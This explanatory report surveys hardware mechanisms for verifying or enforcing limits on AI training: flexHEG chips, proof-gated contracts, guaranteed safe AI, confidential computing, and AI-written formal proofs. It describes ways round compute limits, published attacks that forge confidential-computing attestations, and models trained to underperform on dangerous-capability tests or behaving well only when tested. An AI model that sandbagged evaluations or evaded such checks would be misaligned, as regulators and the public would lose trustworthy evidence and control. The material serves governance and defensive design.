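In the 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues also use receipts to show what a developer has not done. In 30 days, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If receipts for lawful jobs and records of idle time account for 2.5 × 10²⁵, a hidden job on those chips can have used at most about 10²⁴. This calculation doesn't cover chips that produce no receipts.

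Combining receipts privately works only if the device can calculate the claim from them. It can calculate the total number of operations, but not a claim such as "this model is safe", because "safe" has no precise definition. To check a claim like that, an inspector could read the detailed receipts in a controlled room and leave with only what they remember. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could one day replace the inspector and report only its conclusion.

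Another option is to test the finished model and prove which model was tested. The device could hide the model from the tester and the test from the developer. However, a developer might train the model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem. Receipts might show that no such training took place, but it would be hard to do this without revealing how the developer trained the model.

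### Ways round a size limit

Even a perfect count covers only what happens on the monitored chips. If a developer can export a model to ordinary hardware, somebody can train it further there or merge it with other models. Petrie and colleagues think this is unlikely to add more capability than ten times as much computing would have, so they would set the limit for exported models cautiously. They do not support the estimate with an experiment.

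It is harder to stop a developer from building a large system out of separate small ones. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and a developer trains eight networks with 9 × 10²⁵ each, one for law, one for chemistry and so on. A simple program outside the chips sends each question to the right network. Training the whole system takes 7.2 × 10²⁶ operations, but each set of chips records a run within the limit because the networks barely communicate.

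Petrie and colleagues expect a system of linked networks to perform worse than a single network of the same total size. They suggest lowering the limits to account for such systems, or requiring developers to report what each model is for, so that a regulator could notice many similar runs. The device might also require a verified connection to a human user, so that one network could not secretly pass its output to another.

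### The vision they started from

The four methods and the receipts exist partly because a more ambitious plan failed. An appendix to the 2025 overview describes Dalrymple's original vision of a chip that would enforce an agreed ruleset fully automatically, with no software bugs and no way to tamper with it. The chip would not report to anyone, and the authorities would not need to know who owned it or where it was. The ruleset would also limit future rulesets, so that no later update could make the chips report on their owners.

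Petrie and colleagues concluded that important parts of this plan are probably infeasible, at least for the first generations of the technology. Dalrymple is one of the four authors, so the concession does not come from an opponent. They give five main reasons:

- **Intent.** A chip cannot observe what people will do with a result. A search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or attack through them.
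- **Missing definitions.** Many safety properties of advanced AI do not yet have a definition precise enough for a device to check, especially if the developer is trying to deceive it.
- **Flaws.** The plan needs nearly perfect checks, updates and tamper protection. Nobody could justify that much trust in a technology before it has been in wide use.
- **Sovereignty.** States may see a binding international ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty, and it may also be less stable than an agreement based on verification.
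- **Future updates.** It is very hard to stop the people who control the updates from adding an abusive rule later.

The first two reasons apply equally to proof-gated chips, because a proof also needs a precise rule. As a military example, Aarne and Petrie say a chip would have difficulty detecting whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs. They conclude that "the dream of fully locally checked rules" may stay out of reach for years.

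One option is to replace the property people care about with something a chip can measure. For example, Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring developers to use a certain amount of computing to supervise each deployed model. A chip might be able to check this, but compliance would not show that the supervision worked.

The problem with future updates is also largely one of specification. To ban rules that make a chip report to the authorities, the designers would need a formal language for rules and an exact definition of reporting within it. If they banned every rule that made the chip send data out, a new rule could still require a fresh licence each month, and the authority could force owners to report by refusing licences to those who did not. Tegmark and Omohundro's meta-contracts, which were supposed to govern changes to other contracts, would need definitions of the same kind.

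Two months before the overview, Dalrymple's talk had included the power to permanently ban certain kinds of future rule. Such a ban would have to sit in a layer of firmware that nobody could ever change, so the designers would have to get it right the first time. The overview calls this most likely infeasible for early versions. Even if it were feasible, the people who set the rules might choose not to limit themselves.

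Aarne and Petrie discuss a simpler safeguard, a ratchet that only lets rules become more permissive. Owners who were free to refuse updates could get the same effect by installing only those that gave them more options, but they could also refuse security fixes. A permanent fallback ruleset that always allowed some harmless computing would have the same drawback, because nobody could force owners to accept a correction.

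### Registries and inspections

According to the August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, checking rules on the device removes the need for central chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections. By April 2025, however, Petrie and colleagues considered occasional inspections a practical necessity for early versions. Those versions also need a registry, because inspectors need to know where the chips are and who owns them.

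Not everyone shared the memo's position, even in 2024. In the interim report of the same month, Petrie and colleagues wrote that random inspections could supplement the tamper protection. If on-chip checks proved infeasible for complex rules, they suggested analysing receipts after the event instead. The 2025 reports made these secondary options a central part of the plan.

Aarne and Petrie give three reasons for a registry. Inspectors need it to choose chips at random and check them for signs of tampering. Governments need it to know whom to punish when a chip breaks the rules. It also helps governments notice if somebody is collecting ordinary AI chips that have no guarantee processor. A flexHEG system could do without a registry only if its devices were perfectly tamper-proof and could block every violation, and if nobody needed to worry about other chips. Aarne and Petrie think all these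 conditions are very unlikely to be met when governments first rely on the technology.

The registry would list the protected chips, other powerful AI chips, data centres, chip factories and perhaps some chipmaking machines. Inspectors would visit at random, and owners might have to explain any period when a chip was switched off, since they could have used the time to tamper with it.

Random inspection works best against large-scale cheating. If inspectors examine 1 chip in 1,000 and an owner has altered 1,000 chips, their chance of picking at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Aarne and Petrie use this calculation for testing newly made devices. With 100 altered chips, the chance falls to about 10%. A secret training run would need many altered chips, but an attacker might need only one to smuggle out a finished model.

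### Four ways to use the chip

Once the designers had given up the fully automatic version, they broadened the definition of a flexHEG. In the 2025 reports, the same hardware can serve four different arrangements:

- **Verification only.** Owners can run whatever they like and choose what to prove to others. The chip blocks nothing.
- **Binding commitments.** An owner sets a rule for a fixed period and cannot cancel it before the period ends. Others can verify that the rule is in place.
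- **Discretionary licences.** An authority has to approve a particular action, such as a very large training run, or the use of the chip in general.
- **Enforced rulesets.** Every chip blocks whatever the shared rules forbid, and only the agreed parties can change the rules.

Verification relies on a penalty outside the chip, such as sanctions or an end to chip sales. It works badly against terrorists, who may not care about penalties, and against a state that can hide what it is doing. Aarne and Petrie describe a government that lets some of its chips "go missing" and moves them to a secret data centre. If chips regularly disappear for ordinary reasons, nobody can be sure that the government is lying. An enforced ruleset would keep working on the missing chips unless someone broke their protection.

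Binding commitments are a compromise that needs no external rule-maker. Two states could each promise not to train a model above a certain size for a year, and renew the promise three months before it ended. If one failed to renew, the other would have three months' warning. Neither may want to commit first, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that they take turns adding the commitment to more of their chips.

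A licence lets an authority act on things the chip cannot observe, such as a failed audit or a theft. Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely. The owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a "stop" signal, but cannot forge a renewal without the authority's key. Licensing also gives the authority a great deal of power over individual owners, whereas a ruleset normally applies to all owners alike.

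Petrie and colleagues conclude that the best way to preserve the spirit of the original vision is to use the chips only for verification, and perhaps for binding commitments, without forced updates. The chips would still not make their owners report to anyone, as originally promised, although a government could demand a report by law. But the chips themselves would no longer stop anyone from breaking the shared rules, which was also part of the promise.

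The designers keep some role for enforcement. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple say the main benefit is reliable evidence about how companies develop and use AI, but add that the same mechanisms could enforce specific guardrails against misuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest combining verification with enforcement. The chips would block the training of certain especially dangerous kinds of model, and developers of other powerful models would be expected to share verifiable test results.

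## One training run under each proposal

To compare the proposals, suppose a developer wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the limit of 10²⁶, and then offer it to the public as a general assistant. The limit comes from an example by Petrie and Aarne, in which chips halt when a training run reaches that size.

The developer has 100,000 chips that each average 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training consists of 300,000 rounds of 10²¹ operations, and each round takes ten seconds. The run therefore lasts about 35 days and passes the limit on the twelfth day. Four of the five regimes below come from the proposals. The fifth is confidential computing, a security feature some chips already have.

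### Provable contracts

Under Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, the developer must submit the training program with a proof that it performs at most 10²⁶ operations. This program performs more, so no valid proof exists, and the chips reject the program before the first round. If the developer cuts the run to 100,000 rounds, the proof is short. Its loop invariant is that the program has performed 10²¹ operations for each completed round and has completed at most 100,000 rounds.

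But the developer could submit three such programs, each starting from the weights that the previous one saved. All three proofs would be valid, and the model would still be trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations in total. A proof about a program doesn't cover the computation used to produce its input, so the contract would also have to check a signed history of the weights. Provable contracts may check signatures, but Tegmark and Omohundro do not discuss limits on training size. Their closest proposal to such a limit is the token-fed chip, since a regulator could issue only enough tokens for 10²⁶ operations.

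Running the finished model for customers requires another program, which needs its own proof, this time about how the model behaves. Tegmark and Omohundro write that anyone who wants to be sure their AGI never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons must impose those requirements and never run a version that does not provably meet them. The trained network would almost certainly fail that test, so the developer would first have to convert it into ordinary code.

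If that worked, outsiders would know, without seeing the code, that the assistant met its specification. The guarantee would hold even if the developer published the model, because other people's chips would apply the same rule. It would fail on any powerful chip without the safeguard, so the scheme has to cover all sufficiently powerful hardware.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The 2024 framework by Dalrymple and colleagues does not restrict how developers train their models, so the run goes ahead. A size limit could come only from another system, such as the AI that allocates processors in their data-centre example. Its specification includes legal limits on computing, so it should refuse a request for 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

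The framework matters more at deployment, when the developer submits the model with a world model, a safety specification and a certificate from the verifier, and a regulator decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For a general assistant, the world model would have to cover everything people might do with its answers, and nobody has such a model.

A narrower use is more promising. If the developer offered the model as a route planner for drones, the certificate might limit the chance of entering a no-fly zone to 1 in 10,000 per flight, provided the world model is accurate. Outsiders could check the certificate. Only this regime, of the five, offers a number for the risk from a deployed neural network, and that number would not depend on whether the developer had obeyed the training limit.

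### The original flexHEG ruleset

Petrie and colleagues' 2025 overview describes the original flexHEG vision, in which the developer submits the job only to the chips. The guarantee processors check whether the job complies with the shared ruleset. If the developer has declared every operation in advance, the processors block the job at the start. If the processors count operations during the run, they stop it on the twelfth day, and the developer keeps a model that has had a third of its planned training.

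The developer might try to load that model into a new run as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest a three-month delay for outside data, so two waits would lengthen the training from 35 days to about seven months.

Outsiders learn nothing about the job, not even that the chips refused it. They know only that every intact chip follows the same rules.

The developer could also ask the states that control the ruleset to raise the limit. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a new version of the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could change a number within an agreed range. If that range ran from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷, the smaller majority could approve a limit of 3 × 10²⁶. Every other developer would then get the higher limit too, because the ruleset applies to everyone.

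The ruleset could also set conditions for deployment, since a limit on training size does not show that a model is safe. Petrie and colleagues describe "controlled deployment", in which models above a certain size can run only on approved flexHEG chips and only with particular safeguards. Encryption would keep the model unreadable anywhere else. A customer in another country could use it privately but could not copy it or remove the safeguards. The chips could confirm that the safeguards were running, but not that they were good enough.

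### FlexHEG for verification only

If the chips only verify, they run the whole job and keep a record of it. If the developer later asks the guarantee processors to sign a statement that the model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, they will not sign it. The developer can then admit the breach or withhold the receipts. Withholding them leaves 35 days of work by 100,000 chips unexplained, so outsiders can tell that something is wrong without necessarily learning what it is.

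Observers would have another chance to notice when the assistant is deployed because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, they could match every public model to a reported training run. The new assistant has no permitted run to match, so the developer might claim that it is a smaller model that does have one. If the assistant ran on flexHEG chips, they could prove which model it was. Otherwise, users could compare its answers with those of a verified copy of the smaller model, which is weaker evidence. A developer who used the model only internally would avoid these checks, but the chip time used for training would still be unaccounted for.

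The developer can also prove that particular safety tests were run on this exact model and what the results were. This is useful evidence if the tests are good and nobody has trained the model to do badly on them.

The regime relies on how other states respond when they discover a breach. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival blocs to examine whether the threat of retaliation would deter breaches. They assume that each bloc values winning an AI race at up to 1.5 times the existing balance of power, and that the first to break the agreement has at most a 75% chance of winning. They conclude that a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe during the race could keep both sides in the agreement.

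A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that preserving the balance of power is worth 1, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. With a 75% chance of winning and no risk of catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125. A catastrophe risk of about 11% lowers this to 1, the value of staying in. The result depends entirely on the assumed values, and it would take a much larger risk to deter a government that cared much more about winning.

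Aarne and Petrie also argue that verification may be more stable than an enforced ruleset, even though it is easier to break. Under verification, if one bloc starts a forbidden run, the other can start its own as soon as it finds out. Under a ruleset, the second bloc's chips would stay locked until it found a way around the protection, giving the first bloc a longer lead. The argument fails if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, which they do not find very plausible at present.

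### Confidential computing with attestation

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it. The processor runs the job in a trusted execution environment, an area that other software cannot read, and attests to what it has loaded.

According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's early version worked only within a single server in April 2025. A server with eight of the developer's chips would take about 1,200 years to complete this run. Nvidia planned to extend the feature, so this example assumes that it covers the whole cluster.

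The chips do not check the limit, so the run goes ahead. An auditor with the signed record and the complete logs can work out the run's size afterwards, and an automated check could do the same without revealing the model. But the developer can avoid both by using software that doesn't keep the record. With flexHEG, the guarantee processor keeps counting no matter which software the developer uses.

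The physical protection is also weaker. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia did not claim security against sophisticated tampering, and that trusted execution environments sometimes turn out to have serious flaws that an attacker can exploit without opening the hardware. They think this protection may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would find it hard to hide a major attack. It would probably not stop a capable state with unrestricted access to the chips.

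They also suggest adding some enforcement through expiring licences in the chips' firmware, which a regulator would renew only after seeing evidence of compliance. Refusing renewal would punish the developer by stopping later work, but the oversized model would already exist.

At deployment, attestation can help show customers which model they are using. It does not show how the model behaves, so evidence of safety has to come from separate tests.

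### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Thing certified | Standard of evidence | Prevention or detection | Coverage required | Adversary assumed | Who may change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable contracts | A program, before it runs | Formal proof | Prevention | Every powerful device | A superintelligent AI, or people using one | Whoever the meta-contract names |
| Guaranteed safe AI | The behaviour of a deployed system | A risk estimate or limit, at best with a formal proof | Prevention, if someone makes the certificate compulsory | One system | An AI that may behave well only in tests | Left open; a regulator could set the risk limit |
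| Original flexHEG ruleset | A job's compliance with shared rules | Automatic checks by a tamper-protected processor | Prevention | Every powerful data-centre chip | States, including those that openly break the rules | A quorum of states, within permanent limits |
| FlexHEG for verification only | A record of past work | Signed receipts, backed by inspections | Detection | Frontier data centres; every powerful data-centre chip to rule out secret runs elsewhere | States that cheat in secret | The parties to the agreement |
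| Confidential computing | The software and data loaded | Signed attestation and logs | Detection | One system, or each data centre under audit | Software attackers, and companies that fear discovery | The manufacturer for the firmware; the auditor for what counts as compliance |

The coverage column shows the coverage each regime needs to work as intended. A flexHEG ruleset in only a few data centres would do little to stop this developer because, as Aarne and Petrie observe, someone willing to break the rules openly could move the work to chips without the safeguard. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, because inspectors and intelligence agencies would likely notice anyone collecting enough of them for a large cluster.

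### Which proposals are proof-gated

Only provable contracts are strictly proof-gated, meaning that the hardware blocks a program until it has checked a formal proof. The guaranteed safe AI framework may use equally rigorous proofs, but no chip requires them before running a job. The original flexHEG chips block forbidden jobs, but they rely on measurements and the developer's declarations. Confidential computing and verification-only flexHEG let any job run.

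Omohundro's 2025 gatekeeper also falls outside the strict definition, because it requires proofs for an AI's actions rather than for the programs a chip runs. A rule update could still make a flexHEG chip proof-gated.

### Where each proposal asks for more

Of the proposals, Tegmark and Omohundro's requires the strongest evidence and assumes the most dangerous adversary. They say much less about who would control the hardware and don't propose a specific voting procedure for changing its rules.

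The flexHEG reports require much less proof but describe the attackers and the defences in far more detail. Petrie and Aarne expect a company that cheats in secret to involve only a few trusted employees, because anyone who knew might report it. Dozens of people did take part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud, however. A state could use hundreds of specialists in secret, or thousands if it broke a treaty openly. Petrie and Aarne want to make cheating not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances, which is a much lower standard than proof against every attack and one that states already accept in arms control.

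Aarne and Petrie also propose that representatives of each major bloc watch production on site. Guarantee processors would go to randomly chosen testing facilities, and finished devices to randomly chosen customers, so that a saboteur could not steer a faulty batch to an ally. If rival blocs could not agree on a design, each could build its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Each bloc could also supply its own enclosure, one inside the other. This duplication might double the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the system's cost, but they think the proposal would still be viable.

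A proof-gated chip would need comparable arrangements, because a saboteur could tamper with its proof checker just as easily as with a guarantee processor.

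## Demonstrations: verified software, prototypes and attacks on secure hardware

In 2009 researchers in Australia finished a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4, a microkernel (a minimal operating-system core), does what an abstract specification describes, whatever the programs running on top of it try to do. The proof assumes that the processor works as documented, and at first it also assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. At the same rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

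DARPA, the US defence research agency, then tried such software on real vehicles in its HACMS project. In 2015 it let professional hackers attack an unmanned helicopter that ran on seL4 and other verified components. They started with control of one part of the onboard computer and had six weeks, but they could not break into the rest. This test provides evidence beyond the proof, because hackers may find attacks that the proof's model leaves out. Dalrymple draws the strong conclusion from HACMS that in software the defender wins once both sides are as capable as possible.

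The helicopter's security depended on a few small components that experts had spent years proving correct. For a chip that requires a proof for every job, each program would have to take far less work to prove correct. Early language models were not much help. In one test, GPT-4 proved only 20% of theorems taken from the seL4 project.

### Claude's proofs about 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented a joint project with the company Theorem, in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and check for crashes.

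Fuzzing can easily miss a bug that only a rare input triggers. If the trigger is one particular sequence of eight bytes, random testing at a million tries per second would take about 585,000 years on average to find it. Real fuzzers search far more efficiently, but they still cannot try every input, because the number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits.

Anthropic and Theorem turned the existing tests into theorems. Each theorem states that the compiled test program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points,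 the places where a test hands data to a library, and the work took a few weeks.

The theorem's limits matter for chips. Each program runs in a single thread on a RISC-V processor, loads no additional parts while running, and has a fixed amount of memory. The proof uses a mathematical model of Linux as the operating system, and it does not cover library functions that the tests never call. GPU programs typically run thousands of threads at once, so a similar theorem about one would have to account for the order in which those threads read and write shared memory, which the published proofs do not attempt.

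Claude could not prove every theorem, and some were false until Claude had repaired the library. The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. It puts the proofs at about 180 million lines of Rocq in total, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is about 33 lines of proof per instruction. (Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives a total of a billion lines.)

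"Does not crash" is a convenient property because the fuzz tests had already expressed it in code. Two other results from the project went beyond ruling out crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, matches the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behavior.

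That description could itself be wrong. To test it, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard Python interpreter. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases. OpenNET reports that the remaining disagreements, roughly 850, were all known edge cases. The team thus combined a proof about the program with ordinary testing of the specification. A regulator writing rules for AI chips would probably need both, but would often have no existing standard implementation to test the rules against.

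A week later the security firm Zellic described a related result for x86, the instruction set of most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof that covers a Linux process from start to finish, including its standard C library. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. Zellic and its partner V12 combined AI models with expert guidance because x86 is harder to model than RISC-V.

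Both projects prove properties of machine code rather than source code. This suits a proof-gated chip, because the proof covers the code the chip will run, and nobody has to trust the compiler.

### Longer proofs and the 2023 forecast

Mathematics better shows the length of proof that AI can now produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, a proof language, and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had begun a community project with the same goal in 2024 and expected it to take years.

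In October, Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Some 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and that the agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. They also found 34 places where the published argument needed more than a minor correction. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues took a different route from the published one in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

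The seL4 team wrote about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, while Axiom's agents wrote about 1.8 million lines a day. Lines are a poor measure of difficulty, and AI may write longer proofs than people do, but the gap is too wide to depend on the exact measure.

Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 forecast that AI would soon take over the work of finding proofs has therefore held up well. Many of their contemporaries were more cautious. As late as December 2025, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, still described AI's effect on the economics of verification as yet to come. Kleppmann argued that it hardly matters if a model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model must try again. Less than a year later, Keles thought it hard to deny that formal verification had become mainstream, and mentioned that the company Harmonic was verifying hardware designs as well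 as C programs.

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted verification to be fully automatic, and that part of their forecast remains open. In these projects, people still chose the theorem, built or approved the model of the machine, and decided which components to trust. In mathematics, by contrast, the statement to prove had been settled for decades or centuries. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. They give the example of an engineer at Anthropic who asked Claude to formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They call this excellent bug-finding but say it doesn't show that the code is now correct.

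### How long a chip would take to check a proof

Necula and Lee's checker took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check a packet filter. Proofs about larger systems take much longer to check. The best-documented case is Morello, a prototype processor by the chip designer Arm. The proof about its instruction set is about 54,500 lines long, and checking it on a laptop processor takes 7 hours and 20 minutes of computing time and up to 18 gigabytes of memory.

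At that speed, one of Claude's 600,000-line proofs would take more than three days to check. This comparison is very rough because the two projects use different proof assistants. The Morello files also make the software repeat the search for some steps on every check, while a chip would receive a proof with the search already done. Three days might still be acceptable before a 35-day training run, since the chip has to check each program only once, but it would be too slow for a researcher who changes the code twenty times a day.

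The checker also has to be correct. The 300-line Metamath checker that Tegmark and Omohundro cite is short enough to read in an afternoon. Rocq's kernel is far longer, and a 2020 paper on verifying it reported that a critical bug had been found about once a year. Such a bug may let someone prove a false statement. This has not mattered much in practice because mathematicians rarely try to fool their own software, but a developer who wanted to get a forbidden program past a chip would have a strong reason to look for one. A safer design would let Claude work in a rich system such as Rocq or Lean and then translate the finished proof into a simpler language for the chip, though the file would be longer.

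### A proof about a processor

The Morello proof concerns security, unlike most chip verification. Morello is based on CHERI, a design from Cambridge and the research institute SRI International. An ordinary pointer is just the number of a memory cell, and a program can change it to any other number. CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities, which also contain the limits of the memory they may reach. A hidden tag bit marks each genuine capability, and the processor clears the tag if a program tries to write a capability as ordinary data.

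In the earlier example of the eight-cell buffer, the program would receive a capability for cells 0 to 7. If the programmer had typed `i <= 8`, the loop would try to write to cell 8 in its ninth round, and the processor would stop the program with an error. A program can shrink its capability, for example to cells 0 to 3, but can never enlarge it.

The theorem is, roughly, that a program cannot get around this last rule. No sequence of instructions, even a malicious one, can give a program access to memory that it could not already reach through the capabilities it started with. The guarantee lasts until control passes to another part of the system by one of the approved routes. Testing could not establish this, because it would require running every possible program. Instead, the team proved that each instruction respects the rule, and then that any sequence of instructions must too. The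 loop invariant in the first example worked the same way.

On Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge's security researchers, the team reported how much work the proof took. Arm's 62,000-line description of the instruction set became 210,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. Two people spent 24 person-months on the main proof, after 23 person-months of preparation, and generating and running tests took another 17. The total was a little over five person-years, with no help from language models. The team updated the proof as the design changed each week and finished it before Arm sent the chip to the factory. The proof exposed three errors that would have broken the rule, early enough for Arm to correct them.

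The team notes that the theorem covers the instruction set, which defines what each instruction does, but not the circuits that carry it out. Proving that the circuits match would be "beyond the current state of the art". The instruction set does not specify timing or power use, so the proof cannot rule out attacks that read secrets from either. The proof also assumes that instructions run one after another and that no debugger is connected. The software that translated Arm's description into Isabelle is unverified.

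Even so, Morello is the closest of these results to "provably compliant hardware". Arm built working chips that monitor every memory access as a program runs, enforcing a rule backed by a machine-checked proof. The proof is about the chip's own instructions, so the program doesn't need one. If a chip can check a rule one instruction at a time, enforcing it this way may be much easier than asking every developer for a proof. This might work for a limit on the total number of operations, but it would not work for a rule about what a model's answers may be used for, since no single instruction breaks such a rule.

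### Proofs about neural networks

None of the 2026 results proves a safety property of a frontier neural network. Claude is a neural network, but the proofs it wrote are about conventional software.

Researchers have proved safety properties of much smaller networks. In 2017 a Stanford team studied 45 networks for a drone collision-avoidance system and used an automated solver to prove properties. One was that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for "no danger" stays within a fixed limit. Each network had 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights. DeepSeek's V3 has about 50 million times as many parameters.

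Apart from their size, language models are hard to verify because they take text as input, and nobody knows how to define the set of all prompts that ask for help with a weapon. The drone networks take five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, so an engineer can say precisely what "far away and much slower" means.

For language models, the closest work uses the same kind of architecture at a tiny scale. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small one-layer transformers that find the largest number in a short list. Running the network on every possible list gives a proof, but the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the list. Understanding how the network worked let them write much shorter proofs, though these guaranteed less accuracy. The main obstacle was the many small, patternless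 errors in the weights, because a short proof has to allow for them all adding up in the worst way.

Gross and Agrawal also co-wrote the 2026 work on the 123 libraries. Conventional code has a structure that a proof can follow, because somebody wrote it one function at a time. The contrast between the two projects supports Tegmark and Omohundro's preference for certifying code over certifying networks, but it does not show that code can replace the networks.

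### The flexHEG prototypes

Much less is on record about the physical side. According to *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024), a team was already building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts and open-source designs. It would cost less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. The team intended it to give other researchers something to improve and to make discussions with interested groups more concrete, not to meet all the security requirements.

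By April 2025 there was also a device that measured power. Petrie and Aarne (2025) mention it in *Part II* as an example of the simplest kind of retrofit, in which a guarantee processor sits beside the AI chip and measures it from outside. Power use can show whether a chip is busy and may hint at the type of work, but it does not reveal which model the chip is training.

The guarantee processor would have to read the chip's memory to learn more. Petrie and Aarne point out that it could plug into a spare slot in the server, and that Nvidia already lets other companies' devices read GPU memory directly. But Nvidia's confidential computing, which is designed to keep outsiders away from the data, currently blocks such access. An operator therefore couldn't use both the retrofit and confidential computing unless Nvidia changed the feature. Petrie and Aarne think Nvidia may have to change it anyway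 to make confidential computing efficient across many servers.

It is unclear whether either device became the convincing prototype that the August 2024 memo called for by the end of 2025. As first described, neither would have met the memo's condition that nobody can bypass the check without destroying the device. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne still presented their preferred design as a project for someone to take on.

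The two devices therefore say little about how much an attacker would have to spend on each chip. Older products give some indication.

### Enclosures with the highest certificate

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for certifying devices that hold cryptographic keys. At Level 4, the highest of its four security levels, a device must have a complete protective envelope that detects intrusion from any direction with very high probability and immediately erases the secret keys. The device must also stay secure under abnormal voltages and temperatures.

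IBM's 4758, a card for banks and other users of cryptography, reached this level in 1998, as did several of its successors later. Engineers can therefore build a tamper-responsive enclosure around a general-purpose computer, pass an independent laboratory's tests and sell the product commercially. Such a card could run a small proof checker today.

AI chips give off far more heat than these cards, and an attacker would want them for a different reason. Someone who steals a bank's card wants the keys inside it, so erasing them defeats the thief. An attacker would want an AI chip for its ability to compute, which it keeps after its keys are erased unless the design makes it useless without them. The certificate also records the result of tests that a laboratory ran within a budget, and a state could spend far more on attacking a single type of chip.

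A good enclosure does not protect against mistakes in the software inside it. In 2001 two Cambridge researchers, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, showed that an insider with ordinary access could extract bank keys from a 4758 without opening it. They needed about 20 minutes with the card, two days of computation and a $995 commercial circuit board. The sensors had no tampering to detect, because a series of commands that the card's software permitted was enough to extract the keys.

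A formal proof could have prevented this attack. The property to prove, that no sequence of commands reveals a key, has the same form as the Morello theorem about sequences of instructions. The flexHEG designers plan to give their guarantee processor updateable rules and general-purpose software, so they would have more to verify than IBM did.

### Attacks on confidential computing

Attackers have also succeeded against confidential computing, which is much more widely used in data centres than certified enclosures. Petrie and colleagues describe flexHEG as an improved and extended form of confidential computing. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are using confidential computing to build credible records of how a model was trained, but these records are only as reliable as the processor's signature.

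In September and October 2025, academic groups published three physical attacks on the server processors that provide this protection:

- **Battering RAM**, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, broke Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory. The equipment cost about $50.
- **WireTap**, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted the key with which SGX signs its attestations, also on DDR4 servers. The equipment cost less than $1,000.
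- **TEE.fail**, from researchers at the same two American universities, extended this to the newer DDR5 memory and to Intel's TDX, again for less than $1,000. The attacker also needed control of the server's operating system.

Each attack required physical access to the server and defeated the encryption of data in memory. Processor makers had chosen lighter encryption for servers than Intel used in the first version of SGX, because stronger checks on hundreds of gigabytes of memory would have slowed the servers too much. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 11% for protecting an H100's memory traffic gives a rough idea of the overhead that processor makers wanted to avoid.

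TEE.fail is the attack most relevant to AI chips. An Nvidia GPU in confidential mode relies on the processor beside it, and a user checks the attestations of both. With a stolen signing key, the researchers could make an unprotected machine look genuine and run AI work on it, without breaking the GPU itself. An auditor who relied on such attestations would accept a false record of a training run.

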